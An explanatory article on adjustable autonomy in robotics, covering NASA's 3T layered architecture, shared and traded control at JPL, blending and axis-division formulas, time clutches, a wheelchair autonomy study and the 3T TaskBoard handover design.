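# Adjustable autonomy: how people take over or advise robots at different layers of control

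## Robot control layers and the ways a person can step in

Adjustable autonomy is the ability to change how much a robot or other automatic system does without a person while it is running. An astronaut might let a robot arm work through a maintenance list alone, take over its gripper for one awkward bolt, and then return control to the robot. Each transfer of control between robot and person is a handover. NASA's Johnson and Ames centres worked on the idea in the 1990s. Roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University use the term "sliding autonomy" for a version in which control of individual subtasks moves back and forth during a task.

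Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, pointed out that a completely autonomous rover would need software for a great many situations it will rarely encounter, and perhaps a computer that draws too much power. A rover that can ask a person for help is simpler to design. Crew time on Mars would be scarce, though, so they wanted people to be able to intervene wherever they liked but rarely have to.

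Where a person can intervene depends on the robot's software architecture. Many robots in this research have three layers: a skill layer of fast control loops, a sequencer that runs the steps of a task, and a planner.

### One command through three layers

Until about 1985, most research on mobile robots assumed that a robot would sense, build a model of the world, plan, and then act. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, described two problems with this sequence. The world changed while the planner was still computing, and one step with an unexpected result left the later steps running in the wrong circumstances. Gat called the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to press its stop button. Rodney Brooks's Subsumption architecture of 1986 did without plans and connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. Its robots were quick,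 but Gat found no record that the most ambitious of them, a can-collecting robot called Herbert, ever finished its whole task without a fault. Around 1991, at least three groups, more or less independently, combined fast sensor-to-motor loops with a planner and put a sequencer between them.

NASA's version at the Johnson Space Center was called 3T, for "three tiers". *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes how it works. A person might tell a 3T robot on a space station to fetch a lamp and stow it in a pouch. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997) used almost the same task in a simulated station in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*.

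The command reaches the planner first. The planner combines the goal with the robot's other work for the day and produces a partly ordered list of tasks: go to the lamp, load it, stow it, move on to the next site. It handles time, resources and the choice of arm, but leaves out routine details. To start a task, it searches the sequencer's library for a procedure whose success condition matches the task's intended effect.

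In 3T, such a procedure is a Reactive Action Package, a format from James Firby's 1989 thesis at Yale. It contains a test for success and one or more methods, each with the circumstances that suit it. For example, a docking procedure has one method that uses a magnet, for hulls containing iron, and another that uses a gripper, for all other hulls. The sequencer breaks "load the lamp" into smaller procedures until it reaches a primitive step, the smallest it issues, which here is "grasp with the left arm".

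For this step the sequencer switches on one skill to track the lamp's handle through a camera, another to move the hand towards it and a third to close the gripper on contact. The sequencer also switches on an event monitor, a special skill that takes readings from the others and signals when a particular condition holds.

Reports then pass up through the layers. When the gripper closes, the monitor signals the sequencer, which records this in its memory, switches off the grasping skills and starts the step that moves the arm to the pouch. Once the whole procedure's success condition is met, the planner marks the task complete and issues the next one.

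Failures pass up through the same layers. In Bonasso and colleagues' simulation of a station maintenance robot, users could disable an arm joint or a gripper while a plan was under way. When an arm failed, the sequencer substituted the other one, and the planner then changed the arm assignments for later tasks. After enough malfunctions, the planner dropped the plan and sent the robot back to its dock. This depends on skills that detect their own failures, since otherwise neither the upper layers nor a person would have any reason to step in. Gat argued that nobody can write a control loop that never fails on a real robot, but that a programmer can try to write one that always detects its failures.

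The layers run at very different speeds. A skill repeats its cycle in milliseconds, the sequencer in tenths of a second, and the planner in seconds to tens of seconds. Skills also exchange images and sonar readings with one another, while the sequencer receives little more than event signals. A person who steps in at the skill layer therefore has to keep up with a continuous stream of data, while one who steps in at the sequencer deals with a few discrete steps. People can edit the sequencer's procedures and the planner's operators while the robot is running because these are interpreted, whereas skills are normally compiled beforehand. Bonasso and colleagues made it a design rule to put any routine that an operator may need to change during operation in the sequencer or the planner.

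For handovers, the layers' use of memory matters even more. Gat sorted robot algorithms by what they store. Skill-layer algorithms store almost nothing, sequencer algorithms store a record of the past, and planner algorithms store predictions about the future. If a person moves the lamp half a metre, the camera loop detects it in its new place, as long as the lamp is still in view. The sequencer's memory still has the lamp in the old place, and so does any plan based on that memory.

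### Teleoperation, supervisory, shared and traded control

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance, often with a joystick and a monitor. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) puts direct control at one end of a spectrum and supervisory control at the other. In supervisory control, a person sets goals or steps, watches the robot carry them out and intervenes when needed. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the concept in 1967, in work on remote robots. The robot needs only enough autonomy to reach some goals by itself, and the person supplies the intermediate ones.

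In shared control the person and computer are active at the same time, while in traded control they take turns. The distinction goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Papanikolopoulos and Khosla (1992), in *Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control*, tried both on a small task in which a robot with a camera on its hand had to keep a fixed or moving target in view. Under manual control the operator corrected the tracking errors with a joystick. Under shared control the operator commanded some directions of motion while the tracking software commanded the others. Under traded control the whole task could pass between the operator and the software.

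Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, use a stricter definition of "shared control", limiting it to tasks that either party could perform alone under ideal circumstances and in which both act within the same cycle of perceiving and acting. They consider traded control better when the person will have enough time to get back into the task, because the person can safely attend to something else until then. They expect shared control to keep people more aware of what the robot is doing, but concede that solid evidence for its advantage over traded control is lacking. A later user study, *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), compared the two on a telepresence robot. In one condition the robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button and took over; in the other the operator's joystick modified the robot's path as it drove. The outcomes were similar.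 The robot moved at roughly walking pace, so the result may not carry over to work in which a person has a second or two to react.

### The five-step scale

Kortenkamp and colleagues arranged the possibilities in five steps and matched each step to the layers of 3T.

| Step | Who does what | Where the person's input enters |
|---|---|---|
| Teaming | People and robots each act with full autonomy and communicate | Planner, as goals |
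| Supervisory | The robot works nearly alone; a person watches constantly and can stop or correct it | Sequencer, as tasks |
| Traded | The robot does most tasks alone; a person takes complete control for a hard subtask or to get it out of danger, then gives control back | Sequencer and skill layer |
| Guided | A person guides the robot throughout; it avoids obstacles or grasps by itself | Skill layer |
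| Teleoperation | A person controls every movement | Motor servos, bypassing all three layers |

The group describes traded control as a mixture of supervisory and guided control. Guided control is close to what other researchers call shared control. At the lowest level, the person's commands go straight to the servos, so the sequencer issues none of the steps and its record of the task can easily become out of date.

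The paper also uses "tele-operated" as the name of a 3T operating mode in which a person moves the arm while the sequencer keeps running and its event monitors track what the person does. This mode does not bypass the architecture, and it works because the skills that act and the skills that monitor are separate pieces of software, which is an advantage of designing for full autonomy and then relaxing it.

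The scale came from a project that had only just begun. The group had seriously developed only the traded step and had not yet applied the planner to it, so the table is better read as a list of options than of tested systems.

*Tele-Traversability* (2026) gives a newer four-mode scale for remotely driven ground vehicles: direct teleoperation, safeguarded teleoperation, shared control and supervised autonomy. In safeguarded teleoperation, the software can block a dangerous command, but it doesn't infer the operator's intent or generate a corrected path. The scale omits traded control, which makes some sense because trading is a movement between modes, and a system could trade between almost any two of them.

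### Four meanings of "level of autonomy"

Both scales suggest that autonomy is a single quantity that a designer can raise or lower. Dorais and colleagues distinguished four meanings of "level of autonomy" and illustrated each with a rover.

- **The complexity of the commands.** "Find evidence of stratification in a rock" demands more autonomy than "go straight 10 meters".
- **The number of subsystems under automatic control.** A rover that controls both its motion and its science equipment has more autonomy than one that controls either alone.
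- **The circumstances in which the system overrides a person.** A rover that can refuse a harmful command, or recover from a mechanical fault unaided, has more autonomy than one without these safeguards.
- **The duration of operation without help.** A year demands more than a day.

A robot can rank high by one of these four meanings and low by another. One rover might run for months on simple driving commands alone, while another might interpret elaborate scientific requests but not prevent an operator from tipping it over. Two robots at "the same level" may therefore have little in common, and some researchers object to levels of autonomy altogether. The four meanings are still useful for describing a particular takeover. For example, an astronaut who borrows a rover's camera while the rover keeps driving changes the second and leaves the other three mostly unchanged.

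Dorais and colleagues allowed a human user, another system or the robot itself to change the robot's level of autonomy. Control is system-initiative if only the robot can start a handover to the person, and mixed-initiative if the person can start one too. A designer can also set an approval point in advance, where the system stops until a person permits the next action.

### What a handover can lose

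A person who takes over a robot needs situation awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* follows the 1995 definition by human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them next. A rover operator reaches the first level by seeing that the wheels are turning faster than the rover is moving, the second by recognising that the rover is in loose sand, and the third by foreseeing that another metre will bury the wheels.

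People who have only been monitoring automation often lack the later levels, and they are slow or inaccurate when they must take control. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, suppose a supervisor has watched an arm unload nineteen parts without incident, and the gripper jams on the twentieth. Before touching the controls, the supervisor has to work out which part is in the hand, whether the hand is holding it firmly and what the arm was about to do. Traded control is especially prone to this problem because it takes the person out of the loop by design. Designers could allow time for recovery if they knew when the robot would need help, but Abbink and colleagues observed that the limits of what a robot can do change with the situation, sometimes quickly and without warning.

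The robot also has a difficulty when it regains control. Its record of the world and of the task may be wrong after a person has acted, which Kortenkamp and colleagues called the context registration problem. In their extreme case, a person forgets to secure a fastener that the robot's next step relies on. They thought the discrepancy would more often be small, such as a tool left at a slightly different angle from the one in the robot's memory. Good operator displays cannot fix this alone, because the error is in the robot's memory. The robot's sensors must detect the change or the person must report it, and the person may not realise they need to.

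Any robot that a person can take over raises three questions. The first is how control passes to the person and back, and who can start the exchange. The second is which interface the person uses, and at which layer they act. The third is what the person has seen and understood at the moment of handover, and how well the robot's record matches the world.

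## Space and nuclear telerobots: sharing control or trading it

The designers of NASA's 3T started with a fully autonomous robot and relaxed its autonomy to let people intervene. In 1985, engineers at another NASA centre, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, began a telerobot programme that started with manual control instead. A person with a hand controller would do most of the work at first, and automatic functions would take over more of it as they improved. The engineers therefore needed an arm that a person and a computer program could both control, in turn or at the same time.

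### One controller for person and program

*The JPL Telerobot Manipulator Control and Mechanization Subsystem (MCM)*, by Hayati, Lee and colleagues, describes a system with two industrial arms for the work and a third that pointed a pair of cameras. The operator had a hand controller for each working arm. Each hand controller measured movement along and around three axes, and its motors pushed back so that the operator could feel the forces at the robot's wrist. The layers above the arm controller were a run-time controller and a planner, which correspond roughly to the sequencer and planner of 3T.

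The operator's hand movements went almost directly to the arm controller, while a command such as "remove the bolt" went through the planner and the run-time controller first. Both ended up at the same computer, which recalculated the path 200 times a second for one arm and 100 times a second for two.

The JPL engineers treated teleoperation as a kind of automatic motion. A program commanded the arm to hold its position indefinitely, while the computer kept adding the operator's latest small hand movements to that position, so the arm followed the hand. To trade control, the system only had to stop this program and start another. To share control, it ran a program that moved the arm along a path and added the operator's movements to it. The teleoperation program starts from the arm's current position, so the arm should not jump at a handover.

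Removing a bolt involves trading control from the robot to the operator and back. The operator first asks the planner to let her move an arm by hand. The planner passes the request down through the run-time controller, so both have a record that the arm and its surroundings may change. While she works, both receive reports from the arm controller and check that she does not steer into a forbidden area. She then marks the bolt in a camera picture, which locates its head to within a few millimetres, and the camera arm measures its position relative to the robot's hand more precisely. Finally, she gives the command to remove the bolt. The planner splits the command into steps, the run-time controller checks the joint limits, and the arm controller removes the bolt and reports success or failure.

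This only partly solves the context registration problem. The software has a record of the takeover, and the new camera measurement corrects the bolt's position, but not the position of anything else the operator moved.

The operator needed some way to adjust what the arm did automatically, between full manual control and a single command to remove a bolt. *UMI* (Backes and Tso, 1990) presented an interface for describing, simulating and running tasks on a robot with several arms. The operator built a task from "task primitives", ready-made routines with parameters to fill in, such as the surface at which to stop or the force with which to press. Their patent *Telerobot control system* describes how an operator could test a sequence on a graphics simulator, then on a nearby robot arm, before sending it to the distant robot. Both sites held matching routines, so only the parameters and hand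 movements had to be sent between them.

The operator could change parameters during a task or stop it at any time. The remote arm also stopped by itself if a force, a torque or its deviation from the planned path exceeded a limit. According to Backes in *Supervised Autonomous Control, Shared Control, and Teleoperation for Space Servicing*, the system then sent back its status and a code for the cause. An operator taking over therefore learned at once which limit had stopped the arm, but still had to find out why the arm had reached it.

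### Dividing control by axis

The simplest way to share an arm is to give each axis of motion to one party:

v = S v_human + (I − S) v_auto

Here v is the velocity sent to the arm, v_human is the person's command and v_auto is the controller's. S is a diagonal matrix with ones for the person's axes and zeros for the controller's. I is the identity matrix, so I − S selects the controller's axes.

Suppose a robot is pushing a circuit card into a slot. The x and y axes run across the slot and the z axis runs into it. The person steers along x and y, so the diagonal of S is (1, 1, 0). The controller pushes along z to reach a contact force of 15 newtons. Every hundredth of a second, it advances 0.01 millimetres for each newton the force is below that target. Backes used these force settings to slide a real card along its slot automatically; the person steering sideways is added for this example.

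If the slot resists with 10 newtons, 5 are missing, so the controller advances 0.05 millimetres per cycle, or 5 millimetres a second. Meanwhile the person steers at 4 millimetres a second along x and −2 along y, and accidentally leans on the hand controller hard enough to command 20 along z. The commands combine as follows:

| | x (mm/s) | y (mm/s) | z (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's command | 4 | −2 | 20 |
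| Controller's command | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| What the arm does | 4 | −2 | 5 |

The formula discards the accidental push. When the card reaches the end of the slot, the resistance rises to 15 newtons and motion along z stops.

Backes divided the axes this way for a cleaning task in which the robot held a pad against a dome. The operator could slide the pad in two directions along the surface and turn it about the line perpendicular to the surface. The vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) selected her axes, with the first three entries for translation and the last three for rotation. The controller pressed the pad against the dome with 20 newtons, so the operator could choose where to polish but could not press hard enough to damage the surface. If the pad tilted and touched the dome off-centre, the contact force turned it until it lay flat again.

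The division was a little less strict in practice than in the formula. Backes lists force-control gains above zero for all six axes, so the controller apparently also yielded slightly when the pad met sideways resistance.

Hayati and Venkataraman (1989), in *Design and implementation of a robot control system with traded and shared control capability*, had already proposed a controller that would accept commands from a hand device, a planner or both. In a later patent, *Bilevel shared control for teleoperators*, they explain why they let the operator influence only the directions in which the arm was free to move, and left contact forces to the controller at the robot's site. When signals take seconds to arrive, an operator who moves an arm through free space may send it off course, but the arm stays stable. Once the arm touches something, the same delay can make it unstable.

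### Blending, and what happens when the parties disagree

A controller can also combine both commands on the same axis:

u = a u_human + (1 − a) u_robot

The weight a runs from zero, where the robot has full control, to one, where the person does. At one half, the controller averages the two. Hayati and Venkataraman's patent covers both forms of sharing, since each axis can be controlled entirely by one party or have a weight in between. Their weight is the automatic system's share, so it equals 1 − a.

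Blending works well when the two commands are similar, because the robot's command then just corrects the person's. When the commands differ, the average can be worse than either. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar. The person turns left at 0.6 radians a second to pass it on one side, while the planner turns right at 0.6 to pass it on the other. Either turn alone would be safe, but with equal weights they cancel and the chair drives straight at the pillar. If the person's weight rises to 0.7, the chair turns left at 0.24 radians a second, which may be too slow to miss it.

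The human's and robot's commands cancel when a u_human = −(1 − a) u_robot, where a is the weight on the human's command. The only fixed weights that prevent this for every pair of commands are zero and one, which end the blending by giving one party full control. A designer can add an automatic stop, or let one party choose which side to pass on and have the other only smooth the path.

Cancellation can also be useful. When Backes's operators placed a circuit card in its slot by hand, the controller added its own small movements to theirs, with both at full weight. It aimed for zero contact force and backed away by 0.03 millimetres per newton in every cycle. If an operator pushes the card against the edge of the slot at 10 millimetres a second, the controller retreats at the same speed once the force reaches about 3.3 newtons, so the card stops and rests lightly against the edge. The controller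 only reacts to contact, which the operator also wants to keep gentle, so the two are not following different routes.

Sharing control also creates a problem for the planner, even when the arm behaves perfectly. Hayati and Venkataraman point out that a planner that compares the arm's motion with its own command will detect a difference, because the person altered the command on the way, and will record a failure although the task may have gone well. Their solution was to send the combined command back to the planner as the new standard for success. Under pure teleoperation, that standard comes entirely from the person.

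This prevents a false alarm, but if the person steers to the wrong place and the arm follows accurately, the arm still meets the standard. The planner can detect the mistake only with a separate test of the result, such as the success conditions in 3T's procedures.

### Time and position clutches

The JPL operator and her robot acted at the same moment, apart from any signal delay. *Teleautonomous systems* (1990), by Lynn Conway, Richard Volz and Michael Walker of the University of Michigan, describes a system in which the operator and robot need not act simultaneously. The operator steers a simulated arm, shown on the display as a phantom beside the real one, and the real arm follows the phantom's path.

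In ordinary use the real arm reproduces both the shape and the timing of the operator's movements. Conway, Volz and Walker's patent, *Tele-autonomous system and method employing time/position synchrony/desynchrony*, adds controls that separate the two:

- **The time clutch** releases the timing. The system stores the positions in order but ignores how long the operator took to reach them, so the robot can follow the path at its own best speed.
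- **The position clutch** releases the path. The operator can move the phantom about without adding anything to the path. When she re-engages the clutch, the system links the end of the stored path to the phantom's new position.
- **The time brake** deletes the part of the path that the robot has not yet followed, starting with the newest positions. The operator can delete it gradually or all at once.
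- **The time ratio** makes the robot follow the path faster or slower than the operator drew it, by a fixed proportion.

Suppose a robot arm has to cross 60 centimetres of open space at 2 centimetres a second and then grasp an awkward handle. The crossing takes 30 seconds, but with the time clutch released, the operator can draw the path in 5 seconds, which puts her 25 seconds ahead. She then releases the position clutch and tries several angles of approach with the phantom. When she finds a good one, she re-engages the clutch, and only the final position enters the path, so the robot doesn't copy her false starts. If this takes her less than 25 seconds, the robot doesn't have to wait.

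*Tele-autonomous systems*, a paper on the same mechanisms, claims in its abstract that the clutches improved performance even without signal delay. This is easier to believe given that the operator saves time whenever she can plan the easy parts faster than the robot can perform them.

Her lead over the robot makes it harder to respond when something goes wrong. If an obstacle appears 10 seconds ahead of the robot and her path extends 25 seconds ahead, she has to delete at least the last 15 seconds of the path before she can draw a way around the obstacle. She must also keep track of both the robot's situation and the phantom's. If the handle is not where the simulation places it, the phantom may grasp it, but the real arm will miss.

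The phantoms also give a rule for passing control from one operator to another, either of whom may be a person or a program. Each operator steers their own phantom, and the display shows both. To take over, the newcomer steers their phantom towards the first operator's planned path, and the system transfers control when the phantom comes within a set distance of it. The newcomer therefore has to show where they expect the robot to be before they can move it. If the phantom meets the path several seconds ahead of the robot, the newcomer also has that time to get oriented.

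### Letting either side change the level

In the JPL example, the operator decides when to take control of the arm and when to give it back. Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*, tested a mixed-initiative arrangement on a powered wheelchair.

The chair had three levels. At the lowest, it followed the joystick directly. At the middle level, it also blocked any command that would cause a collision. At the highest, it blended the joystick with an obstacle-avoiding planner at equal weights, as in the formula above. Sixteen people without motor impairments drove it through six obstacle courses that combined doorways, a ramp, narrow passages, tight turns and a moving obstacle. They also had to watch for faults on a set of simulated gauges, so that they could not give driving their full attention.

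Drivers changed the level by asking the experimenter to switch it. The software followed a safety rule. It raised the level by one if an obstacle stayed within 0.65 metres for more than three seconds, and lowered it by one if the nearest obstacle stayed more than 0.75 metres away for that long. A sound announced each change, and the driver's request always overrode the software's.

Drivers and software together requested 1,044 changes, an average of 10.8 per trial. Miller and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the changes from different kinds of data. The most informative data came from comparing the person's commands with the planner's. One measure projected the path the chair would take under each command and calculated the distance between the two paths, while a simpler one subtracted one command from the other. Adding the distance to the nearest obstacle improved the predictions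 very little, even though the software's own rule used only that distance.

Disagreement between the person and the planner therefore seems to be a useful sign that the division of control needs to change. Blending is also most likely to fail when they disagree, so a designer could monitor the difference between their commands and trade control when it grows, instead of continuing to average them. The study supports this only in part, because it tested whether the data could predict a change of level, not whether the change was a good one.

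The rule that the driver always wins settles conflicts quickly, and it suits a wheelchair, where too much assistance can make people lose their independence. But it relies on the driver understanding the situation. Someone busy with the gauges might reject help just as the chair approaches an obstacle.

### When to share and when to trade

Shared control suits work that requires two different skills at once. Cleaning a dome, for example, requires choosing where to rub while keeping the force steady. People are good at choosing where to rub, and a force controller can hold 20 newtons without tiring. If they traded control instead, each would have to do both jobs during its turn.

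Trading control suits tasks whose demands come one after another. In Backes's circuit card example, the insertion began with shared control and ended with a trade. The operator guided the card into the opening of the slot while the controller kept the contact gentle. The automatic system then took over completely, sliding the card along with a force of 15 newtons and pressing it into its connector with 60 newtons. This was a good time for the handover because the slot now held the card in line, so a small error in the robot's record of its position would have mattered much less than before the card was in the slot.

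Some tasks allow either shared or traded control. Backes had an operator open a door by turning the hand controller about a single axis, and then had the robot open a door by itself. The robot rotated the door the full 30 degrees only after Backes added virtual springs, which pulled the arm back towards its planned path. Without them, the force controller gave way to the door's resistance, and the door reached 21.6 degrees before it began to close under its own weight. An operator would probably have noticed the door lagging and kept turning.

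JPL's summary of this research, *Shared and Traded Control for Remote Teleoperation*, recommends choosing between shared control and full automation based on how complex and repetitive the task is. This is sensible, but the JPL experiments discussed here showed only that each method could work. They did not have a group of operators do the same job both ways and compare times and errors. *Sharing but Not Caring* did make such a comparison and found no clear winner, so the case for either method depends mainly on the structure of the task.

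### Nuclear sites and the price of a failed attempt

At nuclear plants and waste sites, shielding separates the operator from the manipulator. She may be only a few metres away, and she can see and feel the result of each movement almost at once. Hayati and Venkataraman wrote that existing telerobots left the operator responsible for keeping the arm stable. They accepted this for work on Earth, such as in nuclear power plants, but objected to it in space. A nuclear operator can correct a bad contact before it gets worse, so she has less need for a controller that manages the force.

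The operator may still want automation to save effort, since Hayati and Venkataraman also found fine movements very tiring. Whether she should hand over a step depends on how often the software fails at it and how serious a failure would be.

Robinson (2021), in *Variable autonomy assignment algorithms for human-robot interactions*, turned this into a method for traded control. He first ranked the parts of a task by how often their automatic versions failed, so that a person could take over the least reliable ones. In a pick-and-place experiment, this ranking helped users choose efficient levels of autonomy. A later version of the method calculates a whole plan's expected loss of time, money or accuracy and selects the division of work with the smallest loss. Robinson also applied it to a mobile robot that disinfected surfaces. A whiteboard blocked the operator's direct view of the robot,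 so the operator worked from a camera picture, three distance readings and a sign showing whether the robot was in manual or automatic mode.

A simpler calculation shows why nuclear and space operators might reasonably choose differently. Suppose an automatic grasp takes 10 seconds, while a person needs 5 seconds to take over and 40 to grasp the object by hand, or 45 in total. If the robot tries first and fails with probability p, the expected time is 10 + 45p seconds. This is less than 45 as long as p is below 0.78, so letting even a very unreliable robot try first saves time on average.

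If a failed grasp drops a contaminated part that takes an hour to recover, the expected time becomes 10 + 3,645p, and the automatic attempt is worthwhile only if it fails less than about once in a hundred tries. In orbit, signal delay might stretch the manual grasp from 40 seconds to 400. If recovery still took an hour, the automatic attempt would then be worthwhile even if it failed almost once in ten tries.

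## NASA's 3T TaskBoard: a person performs steps inside the robot's sequencer

When the JPL operator took over an arm, the planner and the run-time controller recorded that the arm and its surroundings might change, but not how. The 3T group at Johnson Space Center wanted the robot's software to track a person's work step by step, so that the robot could continue where she stopped. They had the sequencer assign steps to her as well as to the robot.

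### The person as another agent

The sequencer's procedures, called Reactive Action Packages, already allowed for a person performing a step. In the docking procedure published by Bonasso and colleagues, the magnet method and the gripper method both end with a "wait-for" instruction, which pauses that branch of the task until the skill layer signals that the robot has docked. The instruction depends only on that signal, so it would work equally well if somebody had pushed the robot into place.

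Kortenkamp and colleagues used this property to let a person perform steps in the sequencer's procedures. They first extended the sequencer to control several skill managers, the programs that run each robot's skills, so that one procedure could call on several agents. Then they made a person one of those agents. For example, they added a second method to the grasping procedure. In the robot's method, the sequencer switches on the skills that move the hand and close the gripper, then waits for the signal that the hand has grasped the object. In the person's method, the sequencer displays an instruction, leaves the movement to the person and waits for essentially the same signal. The group described the robot in this mode as "watching and thinking, but not doing".

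Usually the person moves the robot's own arm by remote control, and the arm's sensors report the result. If she has to do the step another way, the robot may need a different sensor. For instance, when a device's electronic on-off control is unavailable, she has to throw a manual switch. The robot can then no longer rely on the device's electrical signal, but it can watch the switch through a camera.

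### A question before every step

The user could choose from three settings. In the autonomous setting, the robot carried out every step. In the teleoperated setting, the sequencer still chose the procedures and their order, but the user controlled every movement. In the semi-autonomous setting, the sequencer stopped before each primitive step and prompted the user to choose whether they or the robot would do it.

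The user could answer this question in four ways. She could give the step to the robot or do it herself, and the question would come up again before the next step. She could also take over all the remaining steps or let the robot finish alone. Kortenkamp and colleagues thought the semi-autonomous setting was perhaps the most useful of the three, because it let someone do a single awkward grasp and leave the rest to the robot.

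The setting also determined what the user saw. During teleoperation, the screen showed the sequencer's task list and the changes to its memory. In the semi-autonomous setting it showed only the task list, and in the autonomous setting it showed neither unless the user asked. This kept the screen clear for people who had other things to do. But someone who has let the robot run alone sees the least just before she takes control, so she has to read the task list and the memory updates before she can safely move anything.

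### A grasp with the wrong arm

The group's worked example is set in StationWorld, a simulated space station with a multi-armed robot. The robot again has to stow a lamp in a pouch. The user wants to pick up the lamp herself, so she chooses the semi-autonomous setting. The robot's left arm is already at the lamp, and its right arm is next to a fire extinguisher.

| What happens | What the arms hold | What the sequencer has recorded |
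|---|---|---|
| The sequencer reaches the step "grasp with the left arm" and asks who will do it. The user chooses to do it herself. | Nothing | Both arms are empty; it is waiting for a left-arm grasp |
| By mistake, she tells the right arm to grasp. | Right: extinguisher | No change; it is still waiting |
| She notices the mistake and tells the left arm to grasp. | Left: lamp; right: extinguisher | The left arm holds the lamp |
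| The robot's cameras check the other arms. | No change | The right arm holds the extinguisher |
| The sequencer asks who will move the arm to the pouch. She answers "robot takes over", and the robot stows the lamp. | Right: extinguisher | The lamp is in the pouch |
| She tells the robot to empty its right arm. | Nothing | Both items are in the pouch |

The sequencer was waiting for a particular event, so it did not treat the wrong grasp as the right one. If it had only waited for the user to press a "done" button, it might have sent an empty left hand to the pouch.

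The right arm's grasp was not part of the task, so the left-arm monitor could not report it. Kortenkamp and colleagues had foreseen this kind of mistake and added camera checks to the person's method for any other arm she could have told to grasp something at that point. Without these checks, the robot might later have tried to pick something up with a hand that was already full.

The example also has some weaknesses. The sequencer did not warn the user about her mistake, so she had to notice it herself. If she hadn't, she might have waited for the robot while the robot waited for her. The robot's record was correct at the end, but the station was not as she had found it, because the robot had put the extinguisher in the pouch, where it usually put anything other than a tool. The robot would know where the extinguisher was, but a crew member might look for it somewhere else during a fire.

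### Separate programs for acting and monitoring

The sequencer could track the user's grasp because 3T's event monitors are separate from the skills that act. When a person does the grasping, the sequencer can switch off the skill that closes the gripper and leave the monitor running. If a single skill both closed the gripper and reported success, switching it off would also remove the report. Kortenkamp and colleagues considered this separation a key contribution of the architecture to traded control.

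A person can also use the action skills. For example, one skill might move the hand of an arm towards a target while avoiding obstacles. The target can come from another skill or from a user at a screen, so a person can choose where the hand goes and still have the robot's help in getting it there. This requires no major change to the skills if the programmers gave them clear inputs and outputs.

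The software above the skills does need changes, though. In *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, Debra Schreckenghost described a fourth layer that the group was adding to 3T to collect information from the other three for a human supervisor. The control software had to report its actions and their intended effects to this layer, and accept requests and manual tasks from people. She learned this from using 3T to control a life-support system.

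Separating the programs doesn't make them fully independent either. In the group's later robot, one process ran all the skills in turn, so a skill that hung could delay or stop the others. The monitors were also skills, so a fault in an action skill could have stopped the monitor meant to report that the action had failed.

### The 1997 requirements

From this first work, Kortenkamp and colleagues drew up a list of what a sequencer needs for traded control:

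1. Both the planner and the user can set the level of autonomy.
2. They can change it while a sequence of steps is running.
3. Procedures include extra sensing steps and questions, to find accidental changes that a person made during teleoperation.
4. The sequencer recognises its own failures and has special methods for asking a person to step in.
5. Periodic monitors look for changes in the world that the current task would not lead the robot to expect.
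6. When the level changes, the person can tell the sequencer about anything that the sensors cannot detect.
7. The user can let the robot carry out a whole group of tasks without further questions, and can insert breakpoints at which the sequencer asks whether to change the level.

The last requirement addresses a nuisance of the semi-autonomous setting. Removing a battery, for example, might take six primitive steps: move above the handle, move down, close the gripper, lift, move to one side and release. If a user needs five seconds to read and answer a question about each step, answering them all adds half a minute to a routine job. It also keeps her at the screen throughout, which defeats much of the purpose of traded control. After answering "robot" five times, she may well do so a sixth time without reading the question. With permission for the whole group and one breakpoint before the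 gripper closes, she answers only one question, at the point where her judgement matters most.

The sixth requirement is harder to meet, because the person has to work out what to tell the robot. Kortenkamp and colleagues suggested using the procedures' own tests for success as a guide. If a manual task should end with a fastener secured and no sensor can confirm it, the software can ask the user about the fastener when she returns control. This would catch a forgotten fastener, their extreme case of context registration, as long as she checks before answering. They also proposed showing her the contents of the robot's memory and a log of its sensor readings from the time she was working, so that she could correct any errors.

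### The TaskBoard

In *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*, Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso describe the stage after StationWorld, a project with a single arm for maintenance work on a space station. The planner assigned some subtasks to the robot and others to people. Some of the human subtasks were done by teleoperation, and others required a person at the site.

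*An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, presented the TaskBoard in 1999. It was a mock experiment bay, with a shielding blanket over a hard cover and the experiment underneath. The robot was an arm with a two-jaw gripper, and it worked with colour cameras on a head that could turn and tilt. The group chose a job that the robot could mostly do by itself but could not finish without people.

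A person first removes the blanket, because the arm isn't dexterous enough. The robot twists two bolts, grasps the cover by its handle and lifts it off. Inside, it exchanges a battery and tightens two maintenance bolts, using its cameras to see how they are positioned. It then inspects a set of crystals, which are green if they are ready and red if they are not. The robot doesn't know their colours in advance. It picks up each green crystal and holds it in front of the cameras, and a human expert decides whether to return it to the bay or replace it with a new one. Finally, the robot puts the cover back on and a person puts back the blanket.

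The person who removes the blanket has to be at the bay because the task takes dexterity, while the expert only provides a judgement and can do that from anywhere with a display. Neither takes control of the arm, though the system allows it, for instance if the expert wants to turn a crystal to see another side.

The handover after the blanket step works like the grasp in StationWorld. The sequencer switches on a monitor that looks for the blanket through the colour cameras. When the monitor detects that the blanket is off, the sequencer reports this to the planner, which starts the next task, so the person doesn't have to announce that she has finished. The sequencer omits its usual question about who will do the step because only one answer is possible.

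### Taking over a joint, a step or the plan

The TaskBoard let a user intervene at all three layers. To move the arm directly, she clicked "Level of Autonomy" and chose "manual". The sequencer brought the current activity to a safe stop and switched on the skills for teleoperation. She could then drag a wireframe model of the arm to a new position on the screen and, once satisfied, send that position to the real arm. The Michigan group's phantom arm served a similar purpose, but on the TaskBoard the real arm stayed still until she sent the command.

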